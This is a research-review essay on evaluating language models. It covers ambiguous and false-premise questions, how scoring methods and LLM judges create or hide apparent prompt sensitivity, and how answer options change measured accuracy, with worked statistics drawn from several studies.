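Most of these experiments use *AmbigQA*. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built it from 14,042 questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and found that more than half were ambiguous. For each question, they collected the plausible answers and wrote a version of the question to fit each one. A later dataset, from *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question that the system could ask the user.

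*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists several sources of ambiguity: missing times ("Who was the president?"), shared names, different versions of a work, missing locations and unclear scope. For example, the scope of "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear because the answer could be a continent or a single battle.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates problems that are visible in a question's wording from those that take knowledge to notice. Anyone can see that "Who won?" is incomplete, but only someone who knows there are two *Jungle Book* films will see the problem with the question about the snake. The paper also covers open questions that are unambiguous but have no finite list of acceptable answers. If someone asks for a name for a cat, varied answers don't mean the model is unsure what the question means.

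Tang and colleagues argue that the right response to an ambiguous question depends on how many of its valid answers the model can give reliably once the question is clarified. They say the model should abstain if there are none, answer if there is one, and ask which reading the user means if there are several.

To estimate this number, their method has the model list plausible answers, write a clarified question for each, and then answer each clarified question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. They acknowledge that a false answer can pass this test if the model repeats it consistently.

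Their rule also means that a model that knows only the 2016 cast should simply answer "Scarlett Johansson", even if it knows that the 1967 film exists. A user who meant the 1967 film could then get the wrong name. Adding "in the 2016 film" would show which film the model assumed, without requiring another question.

Tang and colleagues found that annotation errors in AmbigQA affected their results, so they also compiled a cleaner set of 100 questions. On this set, they retested Hou and colleagues' method with GPT-5.5, adapting it to recover the set of answers the model had learned. It had an F1 of 77.9, compared with 68.5 for asking the model once to list every plausible answer. The comparison somewhat favours Hou and colleagues' method, because Tang and colleagues tuned its threshold for each model and dataset to get the highest score. Tang and colleagues' own method had the best F1 in seven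 of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and its advantage was larger with smaller models.

### Do models ask what the user means?

Su and Cardie tested ten fairly old models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always answered the same questions when asked to answer them. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, from the Claude family, did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

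Su and Cardie describe this as "knowing but not showing", but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Most of the models also labelled many unambiguous questions as ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question as ambiguous would appear to recognize all the ambiguous ones. The prompt for the other test also included an instruction to answer directly, which may have discouraged the models from asking anything.

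Explicitly allowing a model to ask for clarification can help a lot. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) picked one reading of each AmbigQA question as the user's intention and had a model play the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the intended answer 59.1% of the time by default. When the prompt allowed it to ask or abstain, accuracy rose to 67.4%. Showing it ten of its own sampled answers beforehand raised accuracy only slightly more, to between 68.4% and 69.8%.

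For Qwen3-14B, permission alone raised accuracy from 40.1% to 42.8%, but the sampled answers raised it to between 58.8% and 63.8%. The Qwen3 models improved mostly by abstaining. Since Baan and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the questions a model answers, a higher score doesn't mean the model interpreted more questions correctly. The models also had trouble deciding whether to clarify or abstain.

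Longer conversations seem to make the problem worse. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which simulates vague, contradictory or mistaken users, reports that most models ask too few clarifying questions as a conversation gets longer. Large reasoning models weren't consistently better than others.

### Accepting a false premise

Clarifying questions don't help if the user sincerely believes something false. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into prompts with five levels of presupposition. The mildest was a neutral question. The next two suggested, with increasing confidence, that the claim was true. The fourth requested an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one.

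With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge an average of 26% to 42% of false claims when neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, were included. At the strongest level of presupposition, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but some models became less likely to confirm true claims. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims and fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones.

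These five prompts aren't paraphrases. A model told to write a supportive article may do so without changing its assessment of the claim. Although the article can still mislead a reader, the increase in agreement is therefore a poor measure of how wording affects what a model treats as true.

A method can easily make a model reject more false premises if it doesn't also have to make the model accept true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods that extract a question's premises and check them. In one test on cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On general facts, it rejected 94% of the false premises and accepted 76% of the true ones.

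Wang and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that about 13% contained a false premise. With so few questions, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. If 13% of premises were false, the cancer checker would judge only 39% of all premises correctly, while a model that accepted every premise would judge 87% correctly. The checker would be more accurate only if more than about 42% were false. This comparison counts all mistakes equally, but accepting a false belief about cancer treatment may do more harm than questioning a true one.

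Newer models appear to do better at rejecting false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, gives rates of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. It doesn't give a matching rate for true premises, so it is unclear whether the models have avoided the trade-off that Wang and colleagues found.

### What a plain "wrong" hides

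Tests of hallucination seldom measure misreading separately, though nobody appears to have counted how many do. Hao and colleagues described their 2025 benchmark, FaithQA, as the first hallucination benchmark to go beyond checking facts. Its 20,068 problems test whether models omit or invent requirements. SimpleQA has no separate grade for a correct answer to a different question. The "irrelevant" label in the human version of FActScore comes closer to measuring misreading, but it covers any claim that doesn't bear on the request.

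Baan and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate what a single "wrong" grade conceals. They scored answers against one randomly chosen reading and against any valid reading, first with the original question and then with a clarified one. Subtracting one score from the other gives the share of answers that were right only for an unintended reading, in percent:

| Model and question | Right for the intended reading | Right only for another reading | Wrong for every reading |
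|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 59.1 | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, clarified | 68.7 | 5.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 40.1 | 12.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, clarified | 42.8 | 6.5 | 50.7 |

About 40% of Gemini's errors on the original questions were correct answers to another reading of the question. Clarifying the questions removed two thirds of these errors but didn't reduce the share of answers that were wrong for every reading. For Qwen3-14B, clarification nearly halved the answers to unintended readings, but the overall error rate fell only from 59.9% to 57.2% because the model often lacked the fact needed to answer the clarified question.

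The share of unintended readings is probably higher here than in ordinary use, because the intended reading was chosen at random and real users are more likely to mean the common one. Some answers still counted as unintended readings after clarification may be guesses by a model that understood the question but knew only the answer to a related one.

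## How the scoring method creates or hides variance

A scorer can also mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose the reference answer to the Aldmoor Bridge question is "six years", and the model replies "Six years" to one prompt and "It took 6 years" to another. Software that looks for the reference text accepts only the first reply, so the score changes although the answer hasn't. Scoring can also hide changes, since software that rejected every reply would give a steady score of zero even if the answers varied.

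*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of language models' sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. By 2024 many researchers regarded this sensitivity as a basic weakness of the models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues studied the effect of formatting in 2023, and Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reported large differences in accuracy between versions of the same prompt in 2024. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites swings of up to 76 percentage points from formatting alone.

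### Reading probabilities, matching text and asking a judge

Log-likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests, computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt. It takes the most probable option as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer.

Scoring by the next-token probabilities of the option letters can record the wrong answer, as in this example with invented numbers. The correct option is B, and after a prompt that ends in "Response:" the model gives B a probability of 90%. Another prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The model puts nearly all its probability on the word "I", which leaves 0.2% for A and 0.1% for B. The software records A, although the model was about to write "I have chosen option B".

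Answer extraction applies a fixed rule to whatever text the model writes. Some rules are cruder than others. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, Hua and colleagues counted shared words, which gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference is "50 years". For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the software finds the final expression and uses algebra to check whether it equals the reference, so 1/2 can match 0.5.

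A judge model, like the one that grades SimpleQA, can accept "It took 6 years" without a rule for that phrase, but it can make mistakes of its own.

### Twelve templates, scored two ways

Hua and colleagues tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used greedy decoding and put each question into 12 templates, most of which GPT-4o wrote by rewording an original prompt. Of the 12 multiple-choice templates, five specify a phrase for the reply and four label the options with numbers instead of letters. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge.

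The biggest change was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the log-likelihood score under the worst template was no better than chance, even though Gemma was writing the correct answer about nine times in ten.

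The scoring method also affected which model looked best. With log-likelihood scoring, switching the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. Each row compares the same four models under both methods, except that MATH and SimpleQA use all seven. The last column comes from a separate check by human graders:

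| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rule | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the models was still unstable when a judge scored the answers. Hua and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but across all seven models. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.80 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven, so adding models can make a ranking look steadier.

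On the multiple-choice tests, log-likelihood scoring used the probabilities of the options, while the judge scored replies that the models had written. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the models write replies rather than from changing the scorer. NarrativeQA and MATH are cleaner comparisons because both methods scored written replies. The judge helped a lot on NarrativeQA, where the scoring rule was crude, but made almost no difference on MATH, where the rule was carefully designed.

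This is good evidence that bad scoring can produce large, spurious prompt effects. The problem also affects older models. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8.

However, none of the 12 templates rewords a question. For SimpleQA, most of them put a line such as "Channel your inner detective" before the original text, and for MATH, some differ only in their worked examples. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a user asks the same thing in other words. If a vaguer wording of the Aldmoor Bridge question leads the model to give the length in metres, a good judge should still mark that answer wrong.

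### Steady averages and unsteady questions

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct, but their human grading suggests that the effect is more complicated. Three students graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma 2 generated the replies for the multiple-choice tests, and GPT-4.1 mini generated those for the other benchmarks.

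Changing the template changed whether the answer was correct for 6 of the 50 SimpleQA questions and 24 of the 50 GPQA questions. With so few questions, the true share for GPQA could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 62%.

Requiring 12 identical results is strict, and, as with the ambiguity measure that Ganesh and colleagues used, the result depends on how many templates one tries. The graders' results also allow a milder measure. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.67 for GPQA. If a share $p$ of the replies is correct and two random templates give different results on a share $D$ of questions, then

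$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{2p(1-p)}$$

Since $2p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.5, $D$ can't be more than about 0.33 × 0.5, or 16.5%. So although correctness changed at least once on nearly half of the GPQA questions, a single switch of template changed it on at most about one in six.

As in the tests by Ganesh and colleagues, the gains and losses from rewording questions roughly cancel, so average accuracy barely changes. That stable average may be all that matters to someone comparing two models on a whole benchmark, but it is less reassuring to a user who asks one question, because the answer may depend on how they word it.

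The 88% for SimpleQA is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The graders recorded only whether each reply was correct, so 12 different wrong names count as perfect stability. SimpleQA is hard, and GPT-4.1 mini was probably wrong under every template on many of its questions.

### When a label turns into prose

Changing a prompt can also change the form of a reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave them to five small models at a temperature of zero. Some requests were closed-form, asking for a bare label or a single choice. When the prompt changed, the models often replied in conversational prose instead, which Liu and Meng call output-mode collapse.

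Only about 22% of the replies to reworded closed-form requests contained the correct label as a whole word. Exact matching would have accepted even fewer, because it requires the reply to contain nothing but the label. The other 78% were not necessarily false. If the expected label is "positive" and the model writes "The reviewer clearly loved the film", it has judged the review correctly but misread or ignored the instruction, which is not hallucination.

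The 22% rate may not apply to other prompts and tasks. Some variants expanded the request, and a longer prompt may make the instruction to return only a label less prominent. Liu and Meng also found that task type predicted collapse better than model choice did, so a different mix of tasks could give a very different figure.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the label and its format separately. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 short news items into four categories and to return the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases in JSON. They ran a base prompt and three rewordings, each three times. The table gives the share of replies from which software could extract JSON, in percent:

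| Model | Base prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |

For Qwen and Llama, the category itself usually stayed the same, often for more than 90% of the items. Suppose Qwen picks the right category 85% of the time whatever the prompt, and the scorer counts unreadable replies as wrong. Its measured accuracy would then fall from about 84% with the base prompt to 27% with the first rewording. (The replies had a limit of 150 tokens, so a model that began with a preamble may sometimes have run out of room before finishing the JSON.)

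*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes a case where strict scoring would hide variance. Gemma 2 9B answered all 1,319 problems in a school arithmetic test in JSON, but it wrapped each answer in the marks that set off computer code. The parser rejected every answer, so the score was 0% and would have stayed there however much the answers varied from run to run. AloLab, a system that rewrites prompts based on the failures it observes, then added an instruction not to use the marks, and the score on a validation set rose to about 80%.

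### Judges vary too

When a judge model replaces a fixed scoring rule, the measured variance can depend on the judge. Hua and colleagues graded the ARC-Challenge replies a second time with GPT-4o mini, and the results hardly changed for six of the seven models. For the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with the GPT judge and 2.0 points with the Gemini judge. If the Gemini judge had rejected an extra 7% of the replies under just one template, that would be enough to produce a deviation of about 2 points.

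Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how much a judge model's verdicts change when its instructions are reworded. They collected 880 items that people had already labelled and ran 25 judge models from eight developers on them. They ran each judge on each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" was reworded as "Is the following statement accurate?"

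Asking twice in the same words matters because a judge may disagree with itself anyway. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore subtract the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings. They average over judges that agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time:

| What the judge decides | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost through rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
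| Whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Which of two responses is better | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 |

After allowing for the similarity of models from the same developer, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the first two losses were clearly above the 2 points they consider meaningful. More than half of the loss on coherence comes from the scale, since the loss fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low". A judge has more ways to be inconsistent when the scale has more ratings, just as a guessing model has more ways to vary when the list of names is longer.

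The benchmark counted unreadable verdicts as disagreements, the kind of scoring rule that Hua and colleagues criticize. This could explain part of the small losses on relevance and preference, where some judges often failed to give a readable verdict, but not much of the losses on coherence and factuality, where most judges almost always gave one. An earlier version of the benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, had a worse problem. One template asked whether the response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere, and the software recorded judges as inconsistent when they answered both wordings correctly.

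### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

If a judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one instruction and $q_k$ under the other, the agreement across wordings is $\sum_k p_kq_k$. The judge's average agreement with itself is half of $\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Suppose "yes" and "no" are as nearly tied as "Canberra" and "Sydney" were in the earlier example, and rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 52.5% to 47.5%. The loss is only 0.0025 at a temperature of 1, but with greedy decoding the verdict always changes and the loss is 1, the largest possible. A small measured effect of wording may therefore mean only that the judge was noisy.

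Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge inside agent software that handled items in batches and didn't let them set the temperature. On factuality, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91%. Although it was now less reliable, it looked less sensitive to wording, because the measured loss from rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

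### Closer to the grading of answers

The judges in the factuality task had no reference answer, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. Comparing a reply with a reference should be easier. When Hua and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the human majority, kappa was 0.98 on SimpleQA but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the human graders also disagreed more with one another.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently language models judge answers when the judge prompt is reworded, including when grading against a reference. They had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each existing judge prompt and ran five judge models at a temperature close to zero. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 over all tasks and 0.47 for judging the correctness of answers.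 On correctness, the judges varied widely, from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B.

These figures probably understate how well judges would mark SimpleQA answers right or wrong. The correctness task used a scale from 1 to 5, and Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Some rewordings may also have changed the task. In one prompt, the criterion for a response changed from "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend", which a strict reader could take as a higher standard. On average, human annotators rated the pairs of prompts 76 out of 100 for equivalence. But annotators who used the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80, so changes in meaning are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

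Rewording the judge prompt sometimes changed which model scored higher. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on 100 answers per task. On SQuAD v2, where the judge scored correctness, models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, while on one dialogue task the order never changed. They don't compare these changes with the uncertainty from using only 100 answers. Models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places, so the 43.3% may be due as much to how close the models were as to the judge.

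The judge's temperature also affects how much its verdicts vary. When Subasic and colleagues repeated an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39, about as low as the average across reworded prompts at a temperature near zero. Researchers who sample a judge's verdicts at an ordinary temperature could easily mistake this noise for an effect of wording.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the noise by asking two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, to compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. At a temperature of 1, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. At a temperature of 0, 2.8% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's did. Both responses in each pair were good, so the choices were hard. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the responses, so some of the changes may come from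 a preference for whichever response came first.

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten tasks, with 20 verdicts per prompt, and the majority changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than the wording. A judge that picks one response 55% of the time would produce opposite majorities in about 30% of pairs of 20-verdict batches, even with the same prompt.

### Grading the same answer more than once

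An experimenter can separate the judge's variance from the model's by saving every answer and having the judge grade each one several times. The saved text doesn't change, so any difference between its grades must come from the judge. The law of total variance then gives three parts instead of two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid A)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\bar{G}_A \mid W)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[G \mid W])$$

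$G$ is the grade, $A$ is a saved answer, $W$ is the wording of the question that produced it, and $\bar{G}_A$ is the average grade the judge would give that answer over many attempts. The variance of $G$ has three parts. The first is judge noise, the second is variation among answers to the same wording, and the third is variation between wordings.

Suppose the model answers the Aldmoor question correctly 90% of the time under one wording and 54% of the time under another. One judge never makes a mistake. The other gives the wrong grade 5% of the time, at random:

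| Part of the variance | Perfect judge | Judge with 5% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of the same answer | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Answers to the same wording | 0.1692 | 0.1371 |
| Differences between wordings | 0.0324 | 0.0262 |
| Total | 0.2016 | 0.2108 |

The judge's random errors pull both pass rates towards 50%, which raises the total variance but lowers the variance between wordings by 19%. An experimenter who graded each answer once would underestimate the effect of wording and attribute the judge's noise to the model.

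Grading each answer twice is enough to estimate the noise variance, which for right-or-wrong grades is half the share of answers whose two grades differ. If the second judge graded every answer twice, its grades would differ on 9.5% of them, giving a variance of 0.0475. Taking the majority of three independent grades would cut the judge's error rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

In Yagubyan's data, about 55% of the variance in scores out of ten was between questions, and 45% was between repeated scores of the same response. The second share is so large partly because all the responses were good, so they differed little in quality.

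At a temperature of zero, a judge may repeat the same mistake every time, in which case repeating the request won't reveal it. Rewording the judge's instruction while holding the answers fixed is a better test, as is switching to another judge. Both tests could still miss some errors. For example, if one wording of a question leads to longer answers, and judges tend to reject correct answers that are long, that wording will appear to make the model less accurate. To detect this, people would have to grade a sample of answers from each wording without knowing which wording produced them.

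## The same question with and without answer options

An experimenter can test the effect of answer options by asking a model the same question twice, once with the options and once without. Comparing a multiple-choice benchmark with a separate set of open questions works less well, because the questions differ as well as the format. Even when the question is the same, the scoring differs, because software can read off a chosen letter but a free-form answer needs a judge.

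### The day's news, asked both ways

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote five-option questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages. To find out how much the options helped, the team later asked a single day's questions, from April 6, both with and without the options.

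Five chatbots answered 150 questions each and Gemini 3 Pro answered 100, both with and without answer options, giving 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three judge models graded the free-form answers. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever judge graded the free-form answers.

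All three judges agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so the choice of judge hardly matters here. They could still share a mistake, such as rejecting correct answers that are less precise than the reference. The result also covers only one day's news.

Someone choosing between these chatbots would have made the same choice with either format. But a user who relied on the multiple-choice score would underestimate how often to expect a wrong answer, because the error rate was 13% with options and about 29% without.

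### Recognizing an answer and ruling others out

Blind guessing explains only part of this gap. The chatbots answered 71.1% of the questions correctly in their own words, according to the most lenient judge. If they also chose the correct option for all of these, random guessing among five options on the other 28.9% would raise the score to 76.9%, 10 points below the actual result. To reach 86.9%, they must have chosen correctly on about 55% of those other questions, roughly what a person would score by ruling out three of the five options and guessing between the remaining two.

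Suzgun and colleagues also turned off web search for some multiple-choice questions. The chatbots still scored 51% to 61%, although their training data ended before the news broke. Some questions asked about older facts, such as the date the Turkish district of Keçiören separated from Altındağ, so memory explains part of these scores. The chatbots probably got some of the other answers right by judging which option sounded most plausible.

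Ruling out implausible options is one way that a list helps. Another is recognition, in which a model picks out an answer that it wouldn't have written unprompted. Suppose a bridge opened in 1911, and a model answering freely gives 1908 a probability of 30%, 1913 a probability of 25% and 1911 a probability of 20%, with the rest spread thinly over other years. With greedy decoding, it writes 1908. Now suppose that a list leaves the order of these preferences unchanged:

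| Format | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| No options | 1908 (wrong) |
| 1887, 1911, 1934, 1952 | 1911 (correct) |
| 1908, 1911, 1913, 1920 | 1908 (wrong) |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, so its multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as on what it knows. If the wrong options are easy to rule out, the model can choose the right date even when it would have given a wrong one without options.

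A list of answer options prevents a misreading only if it leaves out the answers to other readings. In the main news test, where every question had options, about a third of the errors came from chatbots that had found a source on the right topic but with different details, such as a figure for crude oil imports when the question concerned all imports. Suzgun and colleagues had made some wrong options too broad or too narrow in scope, so a chatbot with the wrong figure could sometimes find it on the list.

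### Six medical cases in two formats

The effect of options was less clear in a medical test. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 difficult patient cases, most with X-rays or scans, to seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

Six of the scenarios appeared in both formats with the same patient and images. That gives 42 pairs of verdicts, one for each chatbot and scenario:

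| Scenario | Passed with options (of 7) | Passed in free response (of 7) | Passed only with options | Passed only in free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative neck condition | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed knee fixation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hip fracture | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Deformity on both sides in a child | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
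| Total (of 42) | 8 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

The verdict changed with the format in 16 of the 42 pairs, and in 10 of those the chatbot passed only in free response. Six of those 10 come from the neck case. Without that case, the verdict changed in 10 of 35 pairs, and in six of those the chatbot passed only with options. Sharma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 25% to 53% for the share of verdicts that change. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval was calculated as if the 42 pairs were independent, but the chatbots tended to fail on the same cases.

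Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect of format is real because the interval excludes zero. But this kind of interval excludes zero if even one verdict changes. It would be better to compare the changes between versions with how often the verdict changes when a chatbot sees the same version twice. The published test can't provide that second figure because it uses only one response per version. The researchers also report that the same chatbot sometimes gave materially different answers to the same case on different dates, so some of the 16 changes probably come from variation between responses to the same wording.

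Two of the 42 pairs passed in both formats, close to the 2.3 expected if passing in one format were unrelated to passing in the other (8 × 12 ÷ 42). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that a chatbot's success with options predicted its success without them.

The surgeon also applied different standards to the two formats. To pass a multiple-choice case, a chatbot had to choose the correct option and interpret the images properly. In one case outside the six pairs, all seven chatbots chose the correct option, but three failed because they had misread the image. A free-response answer passed if the surgeon judged that it would amount to acceptable care. A chatbot could pass the free-response version by describing every reasonable treatment, but fail the multiple-choice version because it had to choose one.

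The options did help with the leg injuries. In free response, only two chatbots gave an acceptable answer, and most of the others missed one of two fractures or made no correct diagnosis. Four passed with options, and the surgeon noted that the list had helped them reach a better diagnosis. Elsewhere the options may have been harder to choose between, because several of the wrong ones were answers that chatbots had given in free response. This resembles the third row of the bridge example, where the list includes the model's most common wrong answer.

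At least one change in result between the formats may have had little to do with the answer options or the grading. DeepSeek passed the pelvic case only in free response. In the multiple-choice version, it responded that the CT scan had not been uploaded, although it had.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) provides older evidence, from psychiatry, that answer options can hide problems. The team wrote 203 questions with five options each, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 91% on diagnosis and 92% on treatment. In free-form answers, however, models with high multiple-choice accuracy could still deviate significantly from the experts' preferred options. Such a deviation isn't always an error, because a free-form answer may suggest a reasonable course of action that wasn't among the options.

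### Rewording a question while keeping its options

None of these paired tests varied the wording of the question, so they show how options affect accuracy but not whether options make answers more stable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested stability using about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of questions on academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the options stayed in the same order. The team ran 34 models and took the most probable option number as each model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

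On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. It gave three or four different answers for fewer than 6% of the questions.

The averages probably understate how much a typical model varies. Six of the 34 models scored almost the same as one another on every benchmark (about 22% on one and 27% on another, for example), as would be expected if all six always chose the same option number. A model that did this would never change its answer, however the question was worded. If these six did, the average for the other 28 models would be roughly 18% to 36%.

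It would also explain a result that puzzled Lunardi and colleagues. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). A model that always picks the same number is perfectly consistent but scores close to chance. Among larger models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was positive (0.79).

Most models scored higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training, which is plausible but hard to establish from six benchmarks. Their test also counts very small drops, because it compares each original score with 1,000 scores from random mixtures of wordings. Averages over thousands of questions vary so little that a drop of half a point could put the original score outside the range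 of those 1,000. The order of the models hardly changed, as in the news test.

Some of the variation may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the meaning was preserved because the number of different answers rises steadily with each added paraphrase. But that number could never fall, because an extra wording can't remove an earlier answer. The average accuracy, which was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, is more reassuring. However, GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragments naturally, which could alter questions that ask how an unfinished passage continues.

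Having the models reason before answering didn't solve the problem. When the team sampled five chains of reasoning for each question and took the majority answer, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. The models were mostly small or mid-sized and are now old, so models trained to reason might do better.

### The pull of an option's position

Options also add a source of variation that free-form questions don't have. Many models favour an option because of its position or label, which researchers call option-order bias. For example, when Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options in Med-HALT, one model changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions.

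Suppose a model chooses option X 60% of the time on its merits, and whichever option comes first gains 20 percentage points. The model then chooses X 80% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two rates gives the underlying 60%, and half the difference between them gives the 20-point effect of coming first. With greedy decoding, the model always chooses X when it comes first and never when it comes second, so someone who tried only one order would mistake the effect of order for a firm preference.

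Experimenters deal with this bias in different ways. Suzgun and colleagues rotated the correct answer through the five positions, so a chatbot that always chose A would score only 20%. This stops position bias from inflating the overall score, but the bias can still cause errors on individual questions. Lunardi and colleagues kept the order fixed, so a change of order could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. But a strong preference for one position could then keep an answer the same across paraphrases that would otherwise have changed it.

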